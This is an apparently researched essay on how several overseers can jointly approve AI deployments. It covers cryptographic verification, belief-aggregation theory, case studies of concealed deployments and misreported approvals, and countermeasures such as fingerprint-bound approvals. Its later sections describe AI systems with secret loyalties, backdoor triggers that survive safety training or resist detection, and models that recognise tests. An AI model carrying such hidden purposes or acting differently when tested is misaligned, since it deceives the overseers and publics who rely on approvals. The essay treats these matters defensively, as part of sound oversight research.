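When a company needs several competition authorities to clear a merger, it often signs a confidentiality waiver, which gives them written permission to discuss its confidential documents with one another. The authorities can then compare the evidence and notice if the company has told them different things, but they still have to trust that the documents are complete. A company can refuse to sign, but refusing looks suspicious to the authorities. Such waivers do not seem to be standard in AI reviews, although a developer could easily add one to its agreement with each evaluator.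 A developer's waiver can't cover a government's classified findings, because the developer has no right to waive their secrecy.

Secure computation replaces the trusted clerk with mathematics. Suppose the overseers want to know only how many of their tests were passes, and the committee and the evaluator have passes (1) while the institute has a fail (0). Each splits its number into three random-looking parts that add up to it, keeping only the last digit of any sum:

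- The committee splits 1 into 4, 9 and 8, which add up to 21.
- The evaluator splits 1 into 7, 2 and 2, which add up to 11.
- The institute splits 0 into 5, 1 and 4, which add up to 10.

Each overseer keeps one of its parts and sends one to each of the others. The committee adds up the first parts and gets 6, the evaluator adds up the second parts and gets 2, and the institute adds up the third parts and gets 4. They announce these three sums, which add up to 12, so the answer is 2. The committee now knows that one of the other two tests was a fail, but not which. The institute can work out that both of the others were passes, because its own test was a fail and there were two passes in total.

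Researchers at Boston University used this kind of method to study pay gaps with payroll data that employers did not want to reveal. Three overseers could easily count their passes this way, but there seems to be no public case of AI overseers doing so. The method keeps each overseer's entry secret but does not check that it is true. If an overseer enters a pass after a failed test, the total will be wrong and nobody can tell. Testing a large model while keeping both the model and the questions secret takes far more computation than counting passes, so developers of such tests have looked at sealed hardware instead, which requires users to trust the manufacturer.

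A zero-knowledge proof lets an overseer check whether a developer reported a test result correctly, without seeing the model's weights. The developer first publishes a digital fingerprint of the weights. After running the test, it produces a mathematical proof that a model with that fingerprint gave the stated answers.

These proofs are still too slow for most safety tests. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proving 500 runs would take more than five days, and frontier models are much larger. Even a fast proof would show only that the developer calculated the answers honestly. The overseer would still have to trust that the test was worth running, that the model did not recognise it as a test, and that the developer has not left out other tests with worse results.

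## Approval by overseers who expect different outcomes

Overseers who have shared every test result can still disagree about the risk if they started from different probabilities. In the worked example, all three started at a 50% chance of danger. Suppose instead that the board committee starts at 20%, because it expects a new model to behave like the developer's earlier ones, while the government institute starts at 80%, because it expects each generation to bring new dangers. The tests produce two passes and one fail. The fail cancels one pass, and the other pass divides the odds of danger by four, so the committee's estimate falls to 5.9% and the institute's to 50%. If both are moderate, the committee approves and the institute refuses.

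The institute's odds start out 16 times as high as the committee's, and they stay that way whatever evidence the two share, provided that they agree on how accurate the tests are. Enough evidence can still bring them to the same decision. After three passes, for example, the institute's estimate is 5.9% and the committee's is 0.4%, so both approve. But after two passes and a fail, the institute refuses, and there is no neutral way to judge whether it is wrong to do so, because the answer depends on whose starting odds are combined with the pooled evidence.

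Once overseers have pooled what they know, they no longer differ in evidence, but they may still differ in their prior beliefs, meaning what they thought before seeing any evidence. The two kinds of difference can be hard to tell apart. An institute's suspicion of new models may look like a prior belief but come from years of experience that its staff have never written down. If so, explaining that experience could change the committee's mind.

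When every overseer approves a deployment but each expects a different outcome, their disagreement is easier to miss than when one of them refuses.

### Approval for opposite reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin calls unanimity spurious when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. The paper criticises the Pareto principle, the idea in economics that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. In his example, the people of a poor country all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. One group dislikes the old way of life and expects an influx of foreign goods and people to sweep it away. The other group loves the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring a little convenience without disturbing it. Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat this agreement as a reason to pay for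 the bridge, though it isn't a reason to refuse either.

The same thing could happen with a jointly owned AI system. Suppose two companies own a system that designs batteries, and both must approve before it starts work. One company sells lithium batteries and the other sodium batteries. The system will turn out to be much better at one type, which will help the company that sells it and hurt the other. Each company is 90% sure that the system will favour its own product. It will gain 10 (in millions of dollars, say) if it is right and lose 12 if it is wrong. By its own estimate, each company's expected gain is

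0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 7.8,

so both approve. But one company's gain of 10 always comes with the other's loss of 12, so together they are certain to lose 2. No single probability would make both approve. The lithium company would need the chance that the system favours lithium to be above 54.5%, and the sodium company would need it to be below 45.5%.

### When sharing evidence reverses the verdict

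Unanimity can also mislead when people have the same prior beliefs but different evidence. In another of Mongin's examples, an urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back without telling the other its colour. An observer then asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely odd or even.

Suppose 5% of the balls are white. Someone who draws a white ball is 95% sure that the other person drew a black one, so they answer "odd". Someone who draws a black ball answers "even", because probably no white balls were drawn. If both answer "odd", the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number of white balls drawn is even. Each person is 95% sure of something false and would change their mind on hearing the other's answer.

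Talking solves the problem for these two people because they agree about what is in the urn. The battery companies could exchange every document they have and still disagree. A trial run might resolve their disagreement, but one of them would then want to withdraw its approval.

### Duels and bets

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, although either could back down. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so each must be more than 83% sure of winning to want the duel (the paper uses 85%). Their true chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one of them is overconfident.

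The duel helps explain a result in economics. Suppose society, like each of its members, has its own values and probabilities and chooses whatever has the highest expected value. Earlier proofs, including one by Mongin, showed that if society must also endorse every unanimous preference, it cannot combine its members' views fairly. At best, it has to adopt one person's values or probabilities outright.

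Gilboa and colleagues avoid this with a restricted Pareto condition, which requires society to follow a unanimous judgement only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. More precisely, if all members are indifferent between two options and agree on the probabilities of each option's outcomes, society must be indifferent too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's values are a weighted sum of its members' values and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities.

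An observer who gave the two battery companies' interests equal weight would refuse the deployment, because the average result is −1 whichever product the system favours. But the theorem allows unequal weights, and an observer who gave nearly all the weight to the lithium company's interests and beliefs would approve.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that even the restricted condition can force society to adopt a preference that everyone would drop after pooling what they know. This can happen when people agree on a probability only because each has different private evidence, as in the urn example.

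*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test for individual deals. Everyone the deal affects must prefer it, and there must be at least one belief they could all share and still prefer the deal. The test is meant to exclude deals that are attractive only because the parties disagree about the facts.

In one of the paper's examples, Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether the price of oil will be above $100 in a year. Ann thinks the chance is two-thirds and Bill thinks it is one-third. Each expects to profit, but there is no shared probability at which both would want the bet, so it fails the test. In another example, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. Barry puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit. Agnes thinks the chance of success is 90% and Barry thinks it is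 30%, but he still expects to gain $0.8 million. Both would accept the deal at any shared probability above about 17%, so it passes.

The battery companies' deal fails the test, but it would pass if the loss were 8 instead of 12, because a shared probability of 50% would then give each company an expected gain of 1. Neither company believes the probability is 50%, so this may seem a weak reason to accept the deal. Gilboa and colleagues deliberately chose a lenient test, reasoning that if each party might be wrong, all of them might be. Applying the test requires knowing only what each party would gain or lose, not what it believes, so it could suit overseers who cannot reveal their evidence. A stricter alternative, which they credit to Gayer, requires every party to have an expected gain under each party's beliefs. The revised battery deal fails that test because the lithium company has an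 expected loss of 6.2 under the sodium company's beliefs.

### The right to act on one's own beliefs

People buy shares and start companies based on beliefs that others consider mistaken, and most of us think they are entitled to. Anyone who wanted to overrule them would have to show that their own probabilities were better. That is often impossible. Gilboa and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that they know of no objective way to measure the probability of a future oil price.

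Critics of spurious unanimity don't necessarily want to ban the deals it produces. The 2004 paper argues only that society shouldn't cite the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, under which a decision is legitimate because the people made it. He thinks spurious unanimity probably causes problems for democratic sovereignty too, but not serious enough to call that principle into question.

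An approval can therefore be legitimate without being evidence that the deployment is a good idea. Legitimacy alone seems enough when two companies are risking their own money, but it is less convincing for overseers, who usually act on behalf of others. If two governments approve a military AI system because each expects it to give its own side the advantage, much of the loss may fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

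Mongin probably goes too far in the other direction by also calling agreement spurious when nobody is uncertain about anything. In this version, everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. One group wants the first effect and puts up with the second, and the other group does the reverse. By that standard, many ordinary compromises are spurious. For example, a developer's board might accept costly safeguards to get the revenue from a release, while a government institute accepts the release to get the safeguards. Gilboa and colleagues do not object to bargains based on different tastes, because tastes, unlike beliefs, cannot be wrong. Their position is more practical for joint authorisation.

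Overseers could reduce the danger by recording with each approval what they expect to happen and how likely they think it is. Incompatible forecasts need not block a deployment, but they would show which overseer is likely to want to withdraw and what news might prompt it.

### One machine, two sets of beliefs

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks how a machine should serve two parties, taking each party's beliefs at face value. His main concern is two countries that might deploy a very powerful AI system together instead of racing to build their own.

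A machine's policy specifies what it will do after every possible series of observations. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would make one party better off without making the other worse off. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if the parties share the same beliefs, such a policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities (numbers for how much they value each outcome), with fixed weights. Critch shows that fixed weights are not enough when their beliefs differ.

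In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. But a robot that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's values would not follow it. Depending on the weights, it would either give the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour or cut it in half.

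Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal only if, for some choice of starting weights, the machine always picks the action α that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o | a) × E₁[U₁ | o, a, α] + w₂ × P₂(o | a) × E₂[U₂ | o, a, α].

The symbols with a 1 refer to Alice and those with a 2 to Bob:

- w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, which are not negative and add up to 1.
- o stands for everything the machine has observed so far, and a for everything it has done.
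- P₁(o | a) is the probability that Alice's original beliefs gave to those observations, given those actions.
- U₁ is Alice's utility, and E₁[U₁ | o, a, α] is the utility she expects, by her own beliefs, if the machine does α now and follows its policy afterwards.

The rule is recursive because these expectations depend on what the machine will do later, so one has to solve the last step first and work backwards. Any policy that follows the rule at every step is also Pareto optimal.

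The robot therefore evaluates each person's interests using that person's own beliefs, and gives more weight to whoever better predicted its observations. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees a red cake. Alice's weight is now 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, cutting it in half scores 10 and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5, so Alice gets the cake. A second observation on which they disagreed just as strongly would change the ratio to 81 to 1 if Alice was right again, or back to 1 to 1 if Bob was.

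This works like a bet, because Alice and Bob each give up cake in the case they think unlikely in return for more in the case they think likely. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares it to two people betting $100 on the year Michael Jackson was born when neither has any other use for the answer. The weights change as probabilities do under Bayes' rule, but a party that predicts well gains influence over what the machine tries to achieve as well as what it expects to happen.

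The cake deal fails the no-betting test because Alice would prefer it to an even split only if the chance of red were above two-thirds, and Bob only if it were below one-third. The deal also wastes value, since two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake only 30. The theorem is still correct, because it is about what each party prefers given their own beliefs. But a policy can be Pareto optimal in this sense and still look foolish to an outsider who thinks at least one party must be mistaken.

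### After the bet is lost

Once the robot sees a red cake, Bob knows he will get nothing. If the robot still needs his consent to act, he has no reason to give it. He might well hold out for half the cake, which would leave each of them with the 20 they could have had without betting. Critch and Russell note that the parties must remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) includes a small simulation in which a machine moves around a grid with two kinds of goal, one for each party. One party believes that every move works as intended, and the other believes that 20% of moves slip. When every move worked, the machine first headed for the goal of the party that expected slips, but turned towards the other party's goal after eight successful moves. Each success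 raises the relative weight of the party that expected no slips by 25%, so eight raise it about sixfold. The losing party, which had expected slips, kept a high estimate of its future reward until the machine turned, and then the estimate fell sharply.

In a second run, the first move slipped, and the party that had thought this impossible immediately and permanently lost all its weight. A party sharing a machine on these terms should therefore avoid claiming to be certain of anything.

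Desai and colleagues observe that a losing party may be tempted to end the cooperation, but no party in the simulation could do so. Making consent irrevocable would prevent withdrawal, but it would be a bad idea for joint authorisation because overseers need to be able to stop a deployment when new evidence shows it to be dangerous. If they agreed to withdraw only for safety reasons, a party that had lost its influence over the machine could easily claim to have found one.

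### Knowing what the other party believes

Critch's result also assumes that the parties have common knowledge of the machine's policy and of each other's beliefs, and have already taken each other's views into account. By Aumann's agreement theorem, rational parties with the same priors could not still disagree, so Critch's result applies to disagreements that come from different priors. If Bob is confident because he has seen something that Alice hasn't, she should find out what it is before betting against him. Critch suggests that she might trade some of her weight for the information, but he leaves the terms of the trade to later research.

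If the parties have to report their beliefs, they may lie. A conference reviewer of the 2018 paper (NIPS, 2018) hoped the rule would discourage this, since a party that lies about its beliefs will predict badly and lose influence. The cake example shows that a party can still gain by lying. Suppose Bob reports his beliefs honestly, but Alice claims to think that red and green are equally likely. If the robot sees red, the ratio of her weight to Bob's is 5 to 1, and she still gets the whole cake. If it sees green, the ratio is 5 to 9, and the robot now cuts the cake in half instead of giving it all to Bob. Under her true beliefs, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, instead of the 27 she would expect if she were honest. Under his own beliefs, Bob expects only 18, which is less than the 20 he would get from an even split.

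Another NIPS reviewer doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work, and thought many would prefer a fair policy to a Pareto optimal one that favours somebody else. Critch points out that a policy ignoring Bob completely is Pareto optimal, because any change that helped Bob would make Alice worse off. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights or guarantee that each party does better than it would with its own machine, so the parties still have to bargain over both.

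### Relying on the machine to keep the bargain

The machine itself has to shift its priorities, so the parties must be able to specify what each values and check that the machine follows the rule. Critch calls specifying values notoriously difficult, and expects that machines will have to learn people's values instead of being told them.

A party that controls the machine's observations can also cheat to win the bet. If Alice could put a red filter over the robot's camera, she would get the cake whatever its colour. In a joint deployment by a developer and a government, the developer would probably run the servers and supply much of the data. The parties might do better to bet with money and keep the machine's priorities fixed. This would be easier to check, and neither party would be left with a machine that had stopped serving its interests.

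Later versions of the theorem do not remove these limits. Critch and Russell extend the argument to contracts and joint ventures, but they do not cover the case where the parties keep some control over the machine after building it, which they leave for future work. That is the normal case for overseers who can withdraw an approval. Desai and colleagues add the simulation, but their theorem is essentially the same.

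Some later research addresses related problems. Critch and Russell asked for bargaining models in which the parties can partly detect each other's intentions. Critch, Dennis and Russell's work on institutions that can read each other's decision rules is a step in that direction, but it doesn't cover parties with different beliefs about the world. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) cites the 2018 paper and concerns objectives that weigh the present against the future differently. Two overseers could disagree in that way even if they shared all their evidence and prior beliefs.

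## Hidden plans and how approvals can be tied to what is deployed

Overseers with different beliefs can still make a deal if they all know what they are approving. This condition fails when one party has a hidden plan, which is an intended use, change or purpose that the party conceals and would expect another overseer to treat as a reason to refuse. That party is usually the applicant, but it can also be an overseer, especially one that also wants to use the system.

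If a developer doesn't know that one of its safeguards has stopped working, it has made an honest error. Secrecy is legitimate if the missing facts would not change the overseers' decision, or if the overseers know that something is missing and can allow for it, as with a clearly marked redaction. Hidden plans take four main forms, and innocent conduct can resemble each of them.

| Form of hidden plan | What the overseers wrongly believe | A similar honest error | A similar legitimate secret |
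|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying without the required approval | Nobody is using the system yet | A team thinks a small trial doesn't count as a deployment | The overseers approve a trial without learning the customer's name |
| Misreporting that approval was given | Another overseer has agreed | A manager mistakes a consultation for consent | An overseer confirms its vote but keeps its reasons private |
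| Widening the scope after approval | The system in use is the one they approved | Engineers don't realise that an approval depended on the part they changed | The developer reports a security fix but doesn't publish the details |
| Building a concealed purpose into the system | The system serves only the purposes they know about | Training produces behaviour that nobody intended | The developer shows its anti-misuse instructions only to a trusted reviewer |

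In the worked example, an unapproved release skips all three tests, so the risk stays at 50%. A false report of approval can be worse. Suppose a system fails a moderate government institute's test, and the developer falsely claims that the board committee and the evaluator have both approved it. The institute infers two passes, puts the risk at 20% and approves, but if neither of the others has tested the system, the risk is 80%. Widening the scope can undo whatever the conditions achieved, for instance if the developer switches off the safeguards.

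### Microsoft's test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review new models for major risks before public release. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and used its models in products such as Bing, so it was both an overseer and a deployer. By late 2023 both companies had mentioned the board publicly, but a forum post, *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, described the details as opaque. The companies don't seem to have published the board's voting rule or said whether it had to approve small trials. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026).

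In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the safety board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the incident in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model was very risky, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. Musk's lawyers used former colleagues' testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), so they had good reason to draw out the most damaging parts.

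It is much less clear who knew about the test. Microsoft's account has changed. In February 2023 the company told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". In June 2024 its spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times (republished in the NZ Herald) that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He also said that a predecessor of the safety board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 release in early 2023. Microsoft later confirmed testing GPT-4 in India, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

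Accounts of OpenAI's role conflict too. In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi summarises an investigation by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey and writes that Altman allowed the test to go ahead without approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's work, claims only that he failed to tell the directors about it. According to Madhyamam Online's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, OpenAI advised against the test, Microsoft went ahead anyway, and OpenAI's leadership did not find out at the time.

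The safety board itself may have learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times that it did, and that it then did nothing to stop a wider release, but he was repeating what others had told him. Fortune (2023) described a complaint from November 2022 in which a user found the chatbot rude and Microsoft's service representative no help.

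The best-supported claim is only that an early GPT-4 ran in India before the safety board had reviewed it. It is unclear whether Altman knew beforehand. If he did, OpenAI's directors were the ones who didn't know, and if he did not, Microsoft also kept the test from its fellow overseer. Microsoft may also have mistakenly thought that a limited test didn't need the board's approval, but this is harder to believe if OpenAI had advised against the test.

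The directors found out by chance. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi quotes the New Yorker's account, in which an employee took one director, Tasha McCauley, aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the company more or less ignored the incident.

### Approvals that nobody had given

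In late 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the safety board had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that Farrow wrote that the most controversial features were among those without approval.

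A false claim that a model is exempt from review can have the same effect as a false approval. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. thezvi identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo and reports that the company's head lawyer denied having given that advice. thezvi also says that skipping the review was not a crazy decision in itself. However, a false claim of exemption stops anyone from arguing about whether skipping the review is sensible.

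People can also make consulting someone sound like getting their consent. In 2024 Altman insisted at an internal meeting that OpenAI's safety teams had been "looped in" on his plan for a chip company. Jan Leike, who co-led one of those teams, wrote to him and urged him not to falsely suggest that the teams had approved the plan.

None of these incidents proves a hidden plan by itself. A busy chief executive might misremember which features a committee had cleared, and Farrow and Marantz acknowledge that the memos they saw contained no single conclusive piece of evidence. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Toner also bases her case against Altman on the pattern. She said in 2024 that he always had an innocuous-sounding explanation, and that after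 years of this the four directors who dismissed him could no longer believe what he told them. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports her court testimony that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media.

Toner found the discrepancy because she asked for the documents instead of accepting a report about them. Few directors would do that for every approval, and an overseer in another company or government may have no right to request them.

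### The 737 MAX

In aviation, an overseer's information can go out of date during its review. The Flight Standardization Board, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decides how much training pilots need for a new version of an aircraft. During the board's review of the 737 MAX, Boeing told it about MCAS, software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down. The board understood that MCAS would activate only in a sharp turn at high speed, which airline pilots rarely make.

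Boeing then extended MCAS to low speeds, including those just after take-off. In an agreement with US prosecutors in January 2021, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots learned of the change in November 2016 and concealed it from the training board. The board's final report in July 2017 did not mention MCAS, and neither did the manuals and training materials that airlines based on it. The board also accepted a computer course instead of simulator training. Boeing had reason to want this because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training, according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

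Other Boeing employees had told a different group at the FAA about the wider role of MCAS, but that group decided whether the aircraft was airworthy, not how to train its pilots. The FAA therefore had information in one office that it needed in another, much like the groups in the hidden-profile experiments.

Under the 2021 agreement, Boeing had to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. The total included a criminal penalty of $243.6 million and $500 million for the victims' families. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States if Boeing kept to the terms for three years. In 2024 they decided that Boeing had broken the terms. They later reached another agreement with the company, and a judge dismissed the case in November 2025.

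Prosecutors also charged Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot. After trying the changed software in a simulator in November 2016, he had written to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". "Unknowingly" describes an honest error up to that day, and the trial concerned what he did afterwards. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him of all four counts of wire fraud. The acquittal is consistent with Boeing's admission, because the jury had to decide whether prosecutors had proved one man's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The case shows how hard it is to prove that someone had a hidden plan, even with his private messages in evidence.

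### Secret loyalties

The system that overseers approve can itself have a concealed purpose. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes AI systems with secret loyalties. Such a system appears to serve the company or government that uses it but covertly advances the interests of one person or a small group. The main risk the report describes is that these systems could help somebody seize power once armies and governments depend on them.

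The head of an AI company might order that a secret loyalty be built into a model, or an employee or foreign intelligence service might tamper with a model during training. Today such a plan would probably need the help of several skilled people, any of whom could refuse or reveal it. Davidson and colleagues argue that this protection will weaken as AI systems take over AI research, because one person could then do the work using AI, without human help. A secretly loyal model could also pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build.

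If nobody intended the behaviour, the model has a flaw and there is no hidden plan. From outside, the two may look the same.

Suppose that 1% of the systems in the worked example have a secret loyalty and pass all three tests, because the tests look for other dangers. Of 1,000 applications, 10 systems with a secret loyalty pass every test, along with about 4 ordinary dangerous systems and 253 safe ones. The share with a secret loyalty rises from 1% before testing to 3.7% among systems that pass all three tests. The total risk among those systems is 5.2%, compared with 1.5% if none had a secret loyalty. If more than about 2.4% of systems had a secret loyalty, a strict overseer should refuse even after three passes.

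Outside inspection can find some hidden purposes, mainly when inspectors see more than the model's answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. However, the teams knew the model was suspect, and the objective affected its behaviour in many situations. A loyalty that appears only in response to a rare trigger would be harder to find.

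Some research suggests such triggers are a serious obstacle. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave well until a particular cue appeared in their instructions, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Follow-up work detected this behaviour quite reliably from the models' internal activity, but researchers had deliberately trained it into those models, and a real loyalty might look different inside. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a trigger that no practical amount of questioning will reveal.

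Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI comes closest to this kind of inspection in late 2026. Apollo will assess four claims, listed by thezvi: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can examine training data and records of changes made during training, which might contain traces of a planted loyalty. But the pilot is about whether models might work against their developer's intentions. A loyalty ordered by the developer's own leaders might not count as a violation, so an inspector would also need to look for favouritism towards particular people.

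### Which countermeasures fit which plan

The table gives a rough judgement of how well six countermeasures would have worked in the three historical cases, and how well they would work against a secret loyalty already in the model when the overseers approve it.

| Countermeasure | India test | GPT-4 features | 737 MAX | Secret loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval bound to a fingerprint | Would have blocked it, if Bing's servers enforced the check | Would have blocked the features, but not corrected the claim | Would have shown that the software had changed | No |
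| Shared approval register | Only if someone knew about the test and looked it up | Yes | Yes, if both FAA groups had used it | No |
| Triggers for re-approval | No | No | Yes, if Boeing had reported the change | No |
| Evidence that bypasses the applicant | Yes, but late | Yes, from the safety board | Yes, from the other FAA group | Sometimes |
| Protected reporting by staff | Probably sooner | Possibly | Possibly | Only if other people know |
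| Penalties | Might have deterred it | Might have deterred it | Did not deter it | Weak, because discovery is unlikely |

### Approving a fingerprint

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, changing a single character produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. An overseer can therefore approve an exact version of a model by its hash, without holding a copy of the weights.

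The weights are only part of what needs approval, because the same model may be safe behind a filter and dangerous without it. The scope of approval is the exact model version, safeguards, users and uses that an approval covers. To bind an approval to that scope, the developer could proceed as follows:

1. It takes fingerprints of the weights, the model's standing instructions, the filters and the list of tools that the model may use.
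2. It puts them in a single document, along with a plain description of the permitted users and uses, and takes a fingerprint of that document.
3. Each overseer checks that the fingerprints match the version it tested, and adds a digital signature that nobody else can produce.
4. The servers refuse to run any configuration that lacks the required signatures.

It is easy to forget to check which version of a model was tested. Nathan Labenz tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022, and recalls in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that the testers knew they did not have the final version. His results were still useful, but nobody could have treated them as results for the model OpenAI released.

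A fingerprint is useful only if someone compares it with the running system. The applicant usually controls the servers, so the overseers need an evaluator on site or hardware that can prove what software is running. In the Indian case, a lock on OpenAI's servers would have achieved little if Microsoft could run the model on its own. Even a perfect lock would not show what a customer is using the model for, so overseers still have to monitor the permitted uses in other ways. A matching fingerprint also doesn't rule out a secret loyalty in the approved model, which would then reach every customer.

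Developers also change their systems constantly, and any change, even a corrected spelling mistake in the instructions, alters the fingerprint. If every change needed three new signatures, overseers would soon sign without reading. They can avoid this by agreeing in advance which changes need a new approval. Sensible triggers include further training, a weaker filter, a new tool or a new group of users, while smaller changes need only a notice. For the 737 MAX, a useful trigger would have been any change to the conditions under which MCAS could activate.

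The overseers should measure changes from the version they approved, not from the previous version. Suppose a moderate overseer approves a system at a 20% risk, and only changes that add at least two percentage points of risk need a new approval. If the overseers measure each change from the previous version, six changes of one point each would take the risk to 26%, over the overseer's limit, without triggering a review.

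### A register that the overseers write

A shared register lists every application, approval, refusal and exemption, with the fingerprint that each decision covers. With one, OpenAI's directors could have checked Altman's claim about the three features in a minute. The register should also name whoever granted each exemption. Without one, Murati had to find out for herself what the lawyers had decided.

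Each overseer has to make and sign its own entries, to prevent disputes about how it voted. The New Yorker reported that Holden Karnofsky, then an OpenAI director, voted against the company's new profit-making structure, according to notes from the time. After a lawyer warned that his dissent might prompt an investigation, the minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his agreement. OpenAI disputes this. It provided the minutes and told the magazine that several employees remember him abstaining.

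A register cannot reveal a deployment that nobody has reported, but it becomes more useful if outsiders can consult it. The Bing user who complained in 2022 could then have looked up the chatbot, found no approval and told the safety board.

### Evidence that bypasses the applicant

After two months of testing GPT-4, Labenz was worried that OpenAI did not have the model under control and would not tell him about its safety plans. He took his evidence directly to a board member, who had seen a demonstration but never used the model. OpenAI heard about the conversation and removed him from the testing programme for talking to outsiders. He writes that when the board member made enquiries, OpenAI staff told her he was not to be trusted, and she replied that she would handle the matter internally.

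This is only Labenz's account, and OpenAI may have had a fair complaint about confidentiality. But the director let OpenAI, the party seeking approval, judge the credibility of someone giving evidence against it. She could have tried Labenz's examples on the model herself in an afternoon.

The November 2026 agreements deal with part of this problem, mainly through Transluce's direct line to the board's safety committee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. If OpenAI declines to confirm something Apollo learned from employees, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

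Overseers can also get evidence from one another. The safety board could easily have sent its decisions straight to OpenAI's directors, and the FAA's airworthiness staff could just as easily have told the training board about MCAS.

### Staff who know about the plan

Employees often know about a hidden plan before any overseer does. The more of them know, the more likely at least one is to report it, by the same formula as in the unilateralist's curse. If each has an independent 10% chance of reporting, a plan that 20 people know about has an 88% chance of being reported, compared with 19% for a plan that two people know about. Better protection for people who report raises each person's chance of reporting. This protection helps less against a secret loyalty that one person installs with the help of AI, because nobody else may know about it.

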